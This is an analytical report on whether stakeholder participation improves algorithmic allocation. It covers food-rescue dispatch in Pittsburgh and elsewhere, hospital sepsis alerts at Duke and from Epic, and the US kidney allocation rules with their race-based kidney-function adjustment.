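Fifteen of the 23 participants completed all the individual sessions. The other eight dropped out after their schedules or jobs changed, but the system still counted votes generated by the models from their first session. On average, those models correctly predicted about 82% of the answers the researchers had held back for testing, but none of the eight had the chance to compare the model with a rule of their own.

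All but one of the participants were white, which Lee and colleagues attribute to relying on volunteers from the charity's contact list. Of the 16 who answered a survey about their background, 14 had at least a bachelor's degree.

The people who eat the food had no direct say. Lee and colleagues explain that clients of the recipient organisations generally did not know how the food reached them and that, for privacy reasons, the charity did not hold their contact details. Staff from pantries and shelters spoke for them. Staff know their clients but also have their own interests, such as deliveries that are easy to store and hand out. A client might have asked for food that someone without a kitchen can eat, which none of the eight factors covers. The researchers planned to include clients in a later version.

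Those who did take part mostly liked the result. They said their involvement made the system fairer, and several became more sympathetic to the charity. But when one volunteer saw how little weight the staff gave to poverty, income and food access, she trusted the charity less, although she still considered the algorithm fair.

### Did participation produce the gain?

Lee and colleagues conclude that participation improved how the algorithm distributed food. In their test, the algorithm did better than the dispatchers, but the dispatchers had used neither the participants' values nor a consistent rule. Either difference could explain the improvement.

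One of the study's results suggests that most of the gain in evenness came simply from having a rule. When the researchers simulated choosing a recipient at random from those able to take the donation, the Gini index was 32, more equal than the voting models' 42. Random choice did not favour poorer areas, however, so the participants' values may have contributed there. Even so, an expert could have put the poverty rate into a formula without asking anyone. A better test would have run such a formula on the same 1,760 donations.

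Projects at other food charities have improved fairness in simulations without any voting by stakeholders. In *Automating Food Drop*, Mertzanidis, Psomas (who had also worked on WeBuildAI) and Verma (2024) designed a rule for an Indiana programme that redirects rejected truckloads of food to food banks. The rule compares the food bank nearest the driver's starting point with the one nearest the destination, and picks whichever has received less food per person served. In simulations of Indiana, food banks ended up with almost equal amounts per person, while drivers travelled 12% further on average than on their best route through a food bank. Always choosing the shortest route gave the best-served people about twice as much as the worst-served. The averages come from runs of 50,000 donations, which would take well over a century at one a day, but the amounts became nearly equal much sooner.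 The programme began using the platform in April 2024.

A national platform that gave each donation to the first organisation to claim it had a problem closer to Pittsburgh's. In several Florida counties, 5% of recipients got half of the donations. *Achieving Rawlsian Justice in Food Rescue* (Benadè and Alptekinoglu, 2023) proposed telling some recipients about a donation before others. If three pantries typically respond at relative speeds of one, two and three, they will claim about a sixth, a third and a half of the donations, and giving the slower ones a head start can even this out. In a simulation, the share of donations going to the best-off 20% of recipients fell from 75% to 30%. However, donations took longer to be claimed, which could spoil perishable food.

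The most recent comparison involves Feeding America, a large American network of food banks. Its system for unexpected donations offered each one to a single local agency, such as a pantry or church, and gave it 90 minutes to reply before trying the next. It stopped after four rejections, and nearly a quarter of these donations went to waste. *Using Data Science to Get Food and Volunteers Where They're Needed Most* (Levitt, 2026) describes how Daniela Saban of Stanford and two colleagues at Yale began by interviewing people at Feeding America and its food banks. They learned that small agencies often let offers pass because nobody was free to check for them or they had no way to collect the food. The old system made this worse by favouring agencies that were likely to accept.

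The researchers' new design offers a donation to several agencies at once, gives them 45 minutes to reply, and uses a ranking to choose among those that accept. In their simulator, waste fell substantially and the distribution became more equitable. Feeding America adopted some of the recommendations, including the shorter time between offers. On its own, a shorter deadline could hurt small agencies that already struggled to reply in time. Levitt credits the updated system with reducing waste and steering more food to smaller food banks, but the article describes only simulator results for the food system.

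Saban also worked on VolunteerMatch, a website that connects volunteers with nonprofits. The researchers again designed the rule themselves, moving an opportunity down the page once people had shown interest in it. In field experiments with real users in Dallas-Fort Worth and Southern California, the number of opportunities with at least one response rose by 8%, with no significant fall in total sign-ups.

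These projects cast doubt on whether voting by stakeholders produced most of the gain in Pittsburgh. They are weaker evidence against involvement in general, because all of the food projects involved the organisations. The national platform chose the goal of helping its worst-off recipients, and the Feeding America interviews revealed why small agencies were missing out. In Pittsburgh, staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but some volunteers' models gave recipients' needs equal weight. One staff member concluded that the charity had mostly been hearing from people who complained. An expert writing a formula alone might have made the same false assumption.

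Voting can also settle how many extra miles a fairer distribution is worth, which expertise cannot. There may be no correct answer, so participants have a good claim to decide, though this argument is more about legitimacy than harm.

### What the charity uses now

The tool that later reached dispatchers is much simpler than the one the participants built. Food Rescue Hero developed this later tool, a feature called Suggested Nonprofits, with Min Kyung Lee, who had led the WeBuildAI project, and another researcher. It removes organisations that are closed or cannot take the food, then gives a higher rank to those that are close to the donor or have not received food recently. Food Rescue Hero does not mention models of individual stakeholders or voting in its description of the feature.

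It also leaves out local need. The developers had identified food insecurity as a relevant factor, but the available data did not cover all the areas where the software operates, and they did not want the feature to work better in some places than in others. The two factors that remain in the ranking, distance and time since the last donation, are close to the two that the charity's staff had weighted most heavily in WeBuildAI. Poverty, income and food access, which mattered more to the other groups, are absent. The reason seems to be practical, but the ranking now reflects the staff's priorities and omits much of what the other participants had added.

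412 Food Rescue's lead dispatch coordinator, Logan Laizure, says the feature has helped staff spread donations to newer and underserved nonprofits and made training easier. Food Rescue Hero's account of the live system gives no figures for how the distribution changed, so readers can't use it to check whether the improvement in the 2019 simulation carried over.

Since May 2025 the charity has also used a tool that gives volunteers an ongoing way to influence its work. Raman, Tang and colleagues, in *RescueLens*, describe interviewing three of the charity's organisers, who were struggling to keep up with more than 1,800 comments a year from drivers. The tool uses a large language model to sort the comments into seven kinds of problem, such as a closed pantry or a donor with no food to give. It also suggests corrections to drivers' directions and ranks the donors and recipients that cause the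 most trouble, so that staff can contact them.

RescueLens flags comments that report a problem and does not decide who gets food. In a test on 125 comments, it found more than 95% of those that reported a problem. It also flagged some that did not, which the designers accepted because staff could discard them. The charity's donor relations coordinator said staff could act on about half of the comments the tool flagged. The comments come only from drivers, so a family that receives food it cannot use has no way to report this through the tool.

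## Sepsis alerts in hospitals, designed with and without clinical staff

Sepsis is a dangerous complication of infection, and hospital alerts for it can hurt patients by raising false alarms or missing cases. These errors are more serious than those of the Pittsburgh charity's software, which wastes a little staff time when it wrongly flags a driver's comment. Doctors and nurses at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina helped design one sepsis alert system, Sepsis Watch. Epic, which makes electronic health records, supplied another, the Epic Sepsis Model, ready-made to hundreds of hospitals.

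Duke's staff clearly changed Sepsis Watch, and the first version of Epic's model did badly in outside tests. But no published study isolates the effect of Sepsis Watch on deaths, and Epic later made its model much more accurate by technical means.

### How an alert can help or harm

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. According to Malcom in *How do we reduce sepsis nationwide?*, it contributes to 1.7 million hospital stays a year in the United States and to one in three hospital deaths. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality.

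An early alert gives doctors time to start antibiotics and fluids. When an alert system misses a patient, staff who rely on it may check that patient less carefully. When it raises a false alarm, the patient may get unnecessary antibiotics and a doctor loses time that another patient needed. Frequent false alarms also lead staff to ignore correct alerts.

Duke had already had this problem with an earlier alert, described in *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019). The alert popped up in the hospital's records system, more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients. Staff cancelled 86% of the notifications, and patient outcomes did not improve.

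### What Duke's staff changed

Frontline clinicians proposed the new project in 2015, and Sepsis Watch went live in the emergency department in November 2018. The clinicians' most important contribution was their view that most failures in treating sepsis came from poor follow-up rather than poor detection, with patients often getting some of the recommended care but not the steps due three and six hours later. The team therefore built Sepsis Watch to track treatment as well as predict who would need it. Data scientists working alone might have built a more accurate alarm without improving follow-up.

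Clinicians also decided what the model would predict. Experts disagree about how to define sepsis, so the clinicians chose criteria close to those in a federal quality measure called SEP-1, and set the cut-offs and time windows themselves. They wanted a model trained on Duke's own records because they expected it to outperform models developed elsewhere.

Clinical leaders prioritized avoiding false alarms when setting the alert rules. In *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) report that the team chose up to four high-risk alerts an hour as a suitable load for one nurse. Clinical leaders then reviewed 50 high-risk cases to check the threshold. About one in five high-risk alerts was correct. On an average day, about 14 patients met the sepsis criteria and about seven more were at high risk.

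The warnings now went to rapid response nurses, who look after deteriorating patients throughout the hospital, instead of straight to busy doctors. The nurses monitored the emergency department's patients on a tablet and phoned the doctor in charge about each worrying case. The doctor decided whether to treat. Nurses met the designers repeatedly to work on the display. An early version let users "snooze" a patient, which hid that person for 12 hours, but the next version kept every patient visible.

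Sepsis Watch was co-designed with clinical staff, who had some power to stop it. The clinical team set targets for improvement before the launch and discussed switching the system off if it missed them. A committee of doctors, nurses and managers approved later changes. The effort took about 8,000 hours of staff time, which many hospitals could not spare.

### Did fewer patients die?

In the six months before the comparison began, 1,377 adults developed sepsis in Duke's emergency department. About 51% of them received antibiotics, a blood culture and a lactate test within three hours, and 122 (8.9%) died in hospital. The team planned to compare later patients with this group. It decided against a randomised trial, partly because the few specially trained nurses might have applied their new habits to the comparison patients too.

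The trial's registry entry, reproduced in Veeva's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, lists 32,003 patients in a single group. Without a comparison group treated at the same time, the trial cannot fully separate the effect of Sepsis Watch from changes in staffing or patient mix. It also cannot show how the system would have performed if staff had not helped design it.

Duke's own claims are encouraging but hard to interpret. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which developed the system, reports that compliance with the three-hour part of SEP-1 doubled after the launch. This refers to the figures Duke reports to the government, which hospitals compile by reviewing a random sample of charts. It cannot refer to the published baseline of 51%, since doubling that would give more than 100%. The institute also says the system could save eight lives a month, which is a projection,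 not a count of lives saved.

HIMSS, a health technology association, credits Sepsis Watch with cutting Duke's sepsis mortality rate by 31%. A lower rate does not necessarily mean fewer deaths. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients with sepsis die, and a new alert then leads doctors to diagnose 450 additional, milder cases in people who would have survived anyway. The rate falls from 10% to 6.9%, a drop of 31%, but 100 patients still die. This may not have happened at Duke, but a convincing study would have to rule it out.

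Some of the praise for Sepsis Watch in the research literature is mistaken. A 2025 review, *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, presents Duke's antibiotic and blood culture figures from before the launch as improvements that the system produced.

The trial's main outcome, compliance with the recommended treatments, is also a proxy. Deaths are a secondary outcome. *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance* (Ford, 2025) reviewed 17 observational studies and found no moderate- or high-level evidence that compliance was associated with mortality. Duke's clinicians had helped build the project around compliance, a measure on which the government already graded their hospital. Even with their involvement, the project relied on a weak proxy, as the health-cost algorithm had.

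The evidence is better for a different system, COMPOSER. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared two emergency departments before and after they introduced it. In-hospital sepsis deaths fell by 1.9 percentage points, and compliance with recommended treatment rose by five points. Patients got antibiotics sooner when nurses reported passing the warning to a doctor, which happened in about 55% of cases. These results make a benefit at Duke more plausible. But only three of the 11 studies covered by *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) measured what happened to patients in practice.

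### The model Epic sold

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. The model's AUROC, a measure of accuracy, was 0.63. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who does not, so guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1.

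At the alert threshold tested, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis even though it flagged 18% of all hospital stays. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight of them to find one case. Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUROCs in external tests from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

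Epic replied that the Michigan study had not allowed for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. In 2022 it released a second version, which hospitals can train on their own patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. The new version was more accurate at every site. When the researchers set each site's threshold to catch 60% of the sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version.

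The new version still misses many patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard its scores during a patient's first hour if a blood count isn't back, so the researchers excluded people who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. If they are counted as missed, the share of cases caught falls from 60% to between 42% and 54%. The alarms are also still a burden, since staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 of them for each case of sepsis that developed within 12 hours. The study did not examine whether the new version reduced deaths.

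Epic made these improvements after outside researchers had published the model's faults, so independent testing can lead to a better system without nurses on the design team. But in August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations still used the old version, while 95 used the new one.

### Why the two systems are hard to compare

It would be a mistake to credit Duke's staff with the difference between the 0.94 that Sepsis Watch scored in one of its tests and the 0.63 that Epic's first version scored in Michigan. The 2026 results for Epic in the table show why.

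| | Sepsis Watch | Epic version 1 | Epic version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | Its developers | Outside researchers | Outside researchers |
| Patients | Emergency department visits | Emergency visits and hospital stays | Emergency visits and hospital stays |
| Definition of sepsis | Close to SEP-1 | Sepsis-3, an international definition | Sepsis-3, an international definition |
| Trained on the hospital's own records | Yes | No | Yes |
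| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |

Each of the first four rows could explain part of the gap. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis that begins outside hospital is easier to predict than sepsis that begins during a stay, which would favour a model tested in an emergency department. Training on local records may matter more, since Epic's second version comes close to Sepsis Watch at some sites. Duke's clinicians deserve some credit because they had argued for local data, but a company can decide to use local data without them.

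Staff involvement also didn't prevent Duke's model from sharing a fault with Epic's first model. Epic's model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. Duke's model used antibiotics in a similar way, although clinicians had reviewed all its inputs. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports that one Duke emergency doctor complained of getting a call roughly an hour after every order for blood cultures.

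The stronger case for involving Duke's staff rests on how doctors responded to warnings. The hospital had used pop-ups before Sepsis Watch, and doctors told Sandhu and colleagues that a pop-up was easier to ignore than a nurse. Even this comparison is imperfect, because Duke changed the model and the way it delivered warnings at the same time.

A ready-made model may also work well if someone is assigned to respond to it. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports an 18% reduction in mortality when a hospital group linked another Epic model, for general deterioration, to its rapid response teams. Staff at one hospital may therefore find a good way of working that others can copy without repeating the whole design process.

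### The work that fell to nurses

Sepsis Watch depended on work that its designers had not fully planned. Rapid response nurses had to phone doctors they barely knew to discuss patients they had never seen, and explain a score that came with no reasons. Some doctors asked whether they could be sued for malpractice if they ignored the warning. Dina Sarro, a nurse quoted in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, recalled having no good answer when doctors asked why the system had flagged a patient.

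The nurses developed their own methods for calling doctors. They read the patient's chart first to show they had done more than look at a screen. They grouped several patients into one call, avoided calling during shift changes and asked doctors how they were before mentioning sepsis. They also kept a paper form because the app lacked functions they needed.

Elish and Watkins argue in *Repairing Innovation* (2020) that the new system disrupted working relationships, and that nurses did most of the persuading and coordinating needed to mend them. They call this "repair work", and it was often hidden and undervalued. An evaluation that counted only alerts and deaths would have missed it, along with any burden on the nurses, who were still responsible for patients elsewhere in the hospital.

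Several nurses told Sandhu and colleagues that they were proud of their new role, and one preferred it to the physical work of the ward. Nurses were also more positive than doctors about the system's accuracy. This may partly be because three of the eight nurses interviewed had helped develop it, compared with one of the seven doctors. But the nurses had also seen data on the programme's success, while several doctors were still asking for feedback on cases they had missed.

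In interviews after the launch, doctors said they disliked interruptions that told them nothing new, so the hospital stopped requiring nurses to call when a doctor had already ruled out sepsis or begun treatment. Two years of joint design had not fixed this problem.

The nurses' work also makes it harder to tell what caused any benefit. Royer (2020), summarizing Elish and Watkins's study *Repairing Innovation*, notes their suggestion that care may have improved because regular phone calls kept sepsis on doctors' minds, and not because of the app's alerts. One doctor said that expecting the next call made them more alert to sepsis. If that explains the improvement, a much simpler model with the same nurses might have done nearly as well.

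### Were patients involved?

Patients had no direct part in designing Sepsis Watch. Sendak and colleagues write that the project's ethics review and the ordinary relationship between patients and emergency staff represented patients' interests, but neither gave patients a say in what the system did. Sandhu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not interview patients either.

Patients probably could not have made the predictions more accurate, and researchers can check for some kinds of unfairness without involving them. Wong and colleagues compared the new Epic model's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity. After accounting for how common sepsis was, they found no group for which the model did disproportionately badly.

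But patients might have wanted a different alert threshold. Duke's team set it to suit one nurse's workload, which is sensible if the hospital can spare only one. Patients, who are the ones harmed by a missed case, might have asked the hospital to pay for a second nurse and accept more false alarms. They might also have worried more than the staff did about unnecessary antibiotics, and the design process gave the team no way to find out.

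## Kidney allocation in the United States, a formula argued over in public

Patients had a more direct say in how the United States allocates donated kidneys than they had in the design of Sepsis Watch. When a donor dies without having chosen a recipient, a national computer system ranks the patients on the waiting list, and hospitals get offers for them in that order. The ranking follows published rules that people wrote and only a board can change, so it isn't machine learning. However, two of the scores it uses come from statistical models of past transplants.

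The case is useful because people argued over the current rules for about ten years and a national registry records what happened to the candidates. Racial gaps in transplant rates narrowed soon after the rules took effect in December 2014. But the evidence that public involvement caused this is weak, and some other patients did worse. Participants in the debate also seem to have overlooked a biased formula for kidney function that was delaying Black patients' access to the waiting list.

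### Three proposals in ten years

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for kidney allocation under a 1984 law. Its old rules ranked patients mainly by how long they had been on the waiting list. According to OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* (2012), many kidneys that could have lasted for decades went to patients with few years left to live. Many younger patients needed another transplant because the kidneys they received wore out.

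David Robinson tells the story of the new rules in his book *Voices in the Code* (2022), which he summarised in a panel discussion that Hendrix (2023) published under the same title. The first plan was to rank patients by "life years from transplant" (LYFT). A patient's LYFT is their expected survival with the kidney minus their expected survival on dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood. Suppose a kidney would raise a 30-year-old's expected survival from 20 years to 35, and a 60-year-old's from six to 12. The younger patient scores 15 and the older one six, so the younger one comes first.

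At a public meeting in Dallas in February 2007, analysts showed that LYFT would raise the share of kidneys going to people in their twenties from 7% to 23% and cut the share going to people in their fifties by about half. Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited kidney disease, told the meeting that LYFT would punish him for looking after himself. He had kept his kidneys working into middle age and would now have a much worse chance of replacing them. Robinson adds that LYFT would have favoured patients who were healthier in other ways, and that these patients tended to be wealthier and whiter.

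OPTN's second plan, published in 2011, gave priority to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. This raised a problem under the Age Discrimination Act, which covers programmes that receive federal money. *Kidney Allocation and the Limits of the Age Discrimination Act* (Eidelson, 2013) explains that the law lets a programme use age as a proxy for something it needs to know but cannot practically measure. A government official accepted age as one input to a survival estimate because it stood in for conditions, such as heart disease, that were missing from the national data. Matching donors and patients directly by age was harder to defend, and OPTN dropped it.

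The third plan became the 2014 rules, which give the best 20% of kidneys first to the 20% of adults with the longest expected survival, after a few priority groups such as patients who are very hard to match. Waiting time remains the main factor for most other patients. UNOS (2012), the nonprofit that ran the system for OPTN, compared the projected effects of the successive plans.

| Plan | Projected life years gained | Share of kidneys going to people over 50 |
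|---|---|---|
| LYFT with national sharing | 34,026 | 10% |
| LYFT | 25,794 | 29% |
| Age matching and longevity matching | 15,223 | 46% |
| Age matching | 14,044 | 45% |
| Longevity matching (the final plan) | 8,380 | 52% |

The compromise kept about a third of LYFT's projected gain. Robinson reports that many of the experts are still angry about this. They have a point, because the life years given up were real losses too, and many would have gone to younger patients under LYFT.

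### How much did the public change?

Robinson's main evidence that participation mattered is that the experts got a very different formula from the one they wanted. UNOS's chief executive was less impressed with public participation, comparing it in an email to putting a toddler's crayon drawing on the wall.

Robinson's test is reasonable, but patients weren't the only people who disliked LYFT. OPTN's own account puts more weight on complexity. A patient's rank could change greatly from one kidney to the next, so hospitals could not tell whose medical tests to keep up to date. *Moving kidney allocation forward*, in which Freeman, Matas and colleagues gave the perspective of a surgeons' society, said that LYFT raised many questions. Legal advice ended age matching. Grawe's speech probably helped defeat the first plan, but LYFT might have failed anyway.

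Most members of the public could take part only through consultation. In a talk for Data & Society, a research institute, Robinson explained that patients, donors and their families must hold at least a quarter of the seats on the board that approves the rules. That share lets them vote on the rules but not veto them. Most of the hundred or so people OPTN thanks for their committee work are doctors.

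Robinson does not recommend the outreach as a model. Grawe heard about the Dallas meeting through a patients' group, and another activist heard about the process from his kidney doctor, who sat on the committee. Anyone from out of town had to find the time and money to travel. Patients who had never seen a specialist had a lot to gain from new rules but were probably the least likely to know about the debate. Robinson contrasts this with participatory budgeting in Brazil, where organisers have invested in things like childcare and food at meetings.

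He is more positive about the information participants had. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), a separate body that analyses the system, produced charts and summaries that everyone could use. Grawe could object to what LYFT would do to his age group because somebody had already calculated the effect. Robinson also found that people's views changed as they heard from one another, and that the extreme options dropped out. By the end, many accepted a compromise they might have rejected at the start, partly because the process had worn them down.

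### Waiting time from the first day of dialysis

A simpler change probably mattered most for racial gaps. Under the old rules, adults could not earn waiting time before joining the list. The 2014 rules count waiting time from the day regular dialysis began, even if the patient joined the list years later.

Suppose two patients started dialysis in January 2010. One patient's doctor referred her immediately, and she joined the transplant list that month. The other learned about transplants much later and joined in January 2014. In January 2015, the old rules would have credited the first patient with five years of waiting and the second with one. The new rules credit both with five. Each year is worth one point, so the second patient gains four points, the same number the rules give to someone who has previously donated an organ.

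Other parts of the rules helped patients who had been waiting a long time. Some people have immune systems that would reject almost any kidney, often because of a pregnancy, a transfusion or an earlier transplant. In 2010, the patients who were hardest to match received 0.09 compatible offers a year, or about one every 11 years, compared with 17 a year for patients without this problem. The new rules give the hardest-to-match patients 202 points and priority for compatible kidneys from anywhere in the country. The rules also let some patients with blood type B, which is more common among Black candidates, receive certain type A kidneys.

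But dialysis time counts against patients elsewhere in the formula, because it lowers their expected survival and therefore their chance of priority for the best kidneys. Under the published equation, a patient without diabetes who has spent five years on dialysis scores the same as an otherwise similar patient who is about nine years older and not yet on dialysis. The equation is also only moderately accurate, correctly predicting which of two patients will live longer about 69% of the time.

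Robinson warns that numbers like these can act as "a moral anesthetic". If Alice gets a kidney because she has more points than Bob, the painful choice between them can look like arithmetic. He thinks some detachment may be useful, as it is for a surgeon, but leaves open when and where people should rely on it.

### Did the racial gaps close?

The early results were good. *New Kidney Allocation System Associated With Increased Rates Of Transplants* (Melanson, Plantinga and colleagues, 2017) compared monthly transplant rates before and after the change, using data from June 2013 to September 2016. The gap between Black and White patients narrowed by 0.29 percentage points, equivalent to about 3.5 transplants a year for every 100 people waiting, and the gap between Hispanic and White patients narrowed by 0.24 points. Neither remaining gap was statistically significant.

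UNOS went further in a report on the first two years, *Odds for receiving a kidney transplant now equal for black, white and Hispanic candidates*. Black patients were 33.3% of the waiting list and 34.5% of recipients of deceased-donor kidneys. These shares are encouraging, but they don't show how long patients waited.

A later study was much less encouraging. Madhusoodanan, Schladt and colleagues (2025), in *Access to Transplant for African American and Latino Patients*, followed 290,763 adults on the waiting list between January 2015 and June 2023. At any given time after listing, Black candidates were 7% less likely than White candidates to receive a kidney from a deceased donor, and Latino candidates were 12% less likely. After the researchers adjusted for medical and social differences, the gaps grew to 22% and 27%.

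These results are compatible with the earlier ones, partly because the adjustment accounts for how long patients had been on dialysis when they joined the list. Only 24% of Black candidates and 22% of Latino candidates joined before starting dialysis, compared with 45% of White candidates. The 2014 rules give credit for years of dialysis before listing, which helps Black and Latino candidates get a kidney sooner after they join. Comparing patients with the same dialysis history removes this advantage, so the gap looks larger. The unadjusted figure better reflects how quickly each group on the list got kidneys. The adjusted figure suggests that Black and Latino candidates still faced obstacles that White candidates with similar histories did not.

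The two studies also cover different periods. Madhusoodanan and colleagues' data start after the new rules took effect, so they cannot show whether the rules made the gap larger or smaller. Melanson and colleagues' data end less than two years after the change. In those months, people who had spent many years on dialysis before joining the list moved towards the top of it, and the improvement could fade once they had their transplants. *The Impact of the New Kidney Allocation System on Length of Dialysis* (Melanson, Basu and colleagues, 2017), a conference paper by several of the same researchers, warned that the improvement might already be waning in some regions.

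The gap is even wider when kidneys from living donors are included. These rules do not allocate those kidneys, which mostly go to a relative or friend. *Identifying when racial and ethnic disparities arise along the continuum of transplant care* estimates that 76% of White candidates received a kidney from a living or deceased donor within five years of listing, compared with 58% of Black candidates and 58% of Hispanic candidates. None of these figures includes people who never reached the list.

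The early narrowing is hard to credit to the public debate. In 2004, OPTN approved a trial of counting from the start of dialysis, and three areas joined it from 2006, before the Dallas meeting. The 2008 version of the LYFT plan also gave credit for dialysis time. Opposition to LYFT may still have helped, since LYFT would have moved kidneys towards healthier patients, who were more often White. But OPTN might well have adopted the new way of counting without any public meetings.

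### Who did worse under the new rules

The new rules mostly redistributed a limited supply of kidneys, so gains for some patients meant losses for others. Healio's *New allocation system reduces racial disparities in kidney transplant* (2017) reports that the transplant rate for White patients fell as the rates for Black and Hispanic patients rose. Healio's *Racial disparities in kidney transplantation rates eased by new allocation system* (2016) describes a study in which younger adults gained access compared with people over 50. OPTN had intended some of these losses, and whether they were unfair depends on whether the old shares were fair.

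The old rules gave children priority for kidneys from donors under 35, while the new ones gave them priority for kidneys that scored well on a quality index. The change was not intended to make children wait longer, and SRTR's simulations forecast that their access would stay the same. But *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Pediatric Kidney Transplantation* (Charnaya, Yu and colleagues, 2021) found that waiting times rose for children of all races after the change. This comparison doesn't prove that the new rules caused the increase, but it casts doubt on the forecast.

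Some professional groups had also worried that young adults with better access to good kidneys would stop looking for living donors. *Racial/Ethnic Disparities in Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (Zhang, Melanson and colleagues, 2017) found no significant change in the rate of living-donor transplants after adjustment.

OPTN also expected more kidneys to travel, because patients who were very hard to match now had priority for kidneys from other regions. Kidneys deteriorate in storage, so OPTN limited travel by giving national priority only to patients incompatible with virtually all donors, after simulating a broader version that would have sent more kidneys away from their home areas. It hoped to reduce waste by offering the lowest-quality kidneys over a wider area from the start, since hospitals with long waiting lists were more willing to use them. OPTN planned to monitor storage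 times and discarded kidneys after the launch. Without those results, we cannot tell from narrower racial gaps whether patients as a whole were better off.

According to Robinson, geography hardly came up in the debate, even though where patients lived affected their access more than any other factor that wasn't supposed to matter. In November 2017, Miriam Holman, a New York patient who urgently needed a lung, sued because a lung from nearby New Jersey could go to someone there who needed it less. Within days, pressure from the case led OPTN to replace its zones for lungs with circles around donor hospitals, settling a question that a decade of meetings had left alone. Robinson concludes that knowledge and participation don't always bring power.

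The change came more slowly for kidneys. OPTN (2019) took public comments for two months before its board considered new boundaries, and circles with a radius of 250 miles replaced the old ones in March 2021. Hospitals with many local donors and short waiting lists had benefited from the old boundaries and stood to lose kidneys to busier neighbours. In a letter, the federal health department (HHS, 2021) replied to several unnamed transplant hospitals that had asked it to stop the plan.

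Black candidates may have benefited from the circles. In Madhusoodanan and colleagues' adjusted figures, Black candidates' disadvantage compared with White candidates fell from 26% before March 2021 to 12.5% afterwards. Other things changed during those years, so the circles may not explain the whole drop. Even so, a reform largely absent from the ten-year debate might have done as much for racial equality as the rules the debate produced.

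### The race adjustment in kidney tests

Patients who are not yet on dialysis can also accumulate waiting time, but only once they are on the list and their glomerular filtration rate (GFR), a measure of how fast the kidneys filter blood, is 20 or less. Doctors usually estimate GFR with an equation that uses the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product.

From 1999, a widely used equation also adjusted for race, which made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than those of other patients with the same test result. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) traces the adjustment to studies with few Black patients and to a false theory about differences in creatinine.

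Suppose the adjustment raises estimates by 16%. A Black patient whose unadjusted estimate is 18 gets an adjusted estimate of 20.9 and cannot earn waiting time, while a White patient with the same blood test, age and sex can. The Black patient has to wait until her unadjusted estimate falls to about 17.2. If it drops by two points a year, she qualifies about 17 months later than she would without the adjustment.

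There is some direct evidence that the adjustment caused delays. Healio's *Black patients coded non-Black in GFR estimation wait-listed earlier for kidney transplant* (2021) describes a study in which Black patients joined the list earlier if their estimates left out the race term. The time until they needed dialysis or a transplant did not change, so faster disease progression probably doesn't explain the earlier listing.

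The public process does not seem to have examined this. OPTN's 2012 proposal kept the existing threshold, a "measured or calculated" GFR of 20, and its section on waiting time does not specify an equation or mention the race adjustment. Yet race was prominent elsewhere in the document. One of the proposal's aims was to reduce racial differences in access, and it forecast who would get kidneys by ethnicity. It also included the formula for kidney quality, in which having an African American donor raises a kidney's estimated risk of failure by about 20%.

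The adjustment was easy to overlook because it was not part of the formula under debate. A laboratory or clinic had already applied the equation before a patient's GFR reached the allocation system. Kidney doctors knew about the equation, and the committee included many of them. Robinson argues that algorithms shift people's moral attention, so that people discuss the choices built into the formula but not its surroundings, such as geography and who reaches the list at all. The race adjustment fits the second example.

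Debating only the visible formula can therefore leave a serious bias in place. A patient whose test delays her by 17 months loses about 1.4 points, however fairly the rules value a year of waiting. The 2014 reform corrected how waiting time was counted for people who joined the list after starting dialysis, but not for people trying to join before starting it. *Structural Barriers Underlying Kidney and Liver Transplant Inequity in Hispanic Americans* reports that gaps in transplants before dialysis persisted for Black and Hispanic candidates and slightly worsened in the years after the reform. The race adjustment could explain only part of this, since it did not apply to most Hispanic patients.

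Inviting more patients would not necessarily have exposed the problem, because a patient cannot tell from her symptoms that an equation has raised her result. Participants would have had a better chance of finding it if OPTN had shown them who produced each number in the formula and how.

### Giving back the lost time

OPTN banned race-based equations in July 2022. SRTR (2024) describes the correction that followed in January 2023. Transplant programmes had to look for Black candidates whose old results were above 20 with the race adjustment but would have been 20 or below without it. These patients' waiting time now starts from the date of the old test. The OPTN board had approved the policy unanimously, according to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*.

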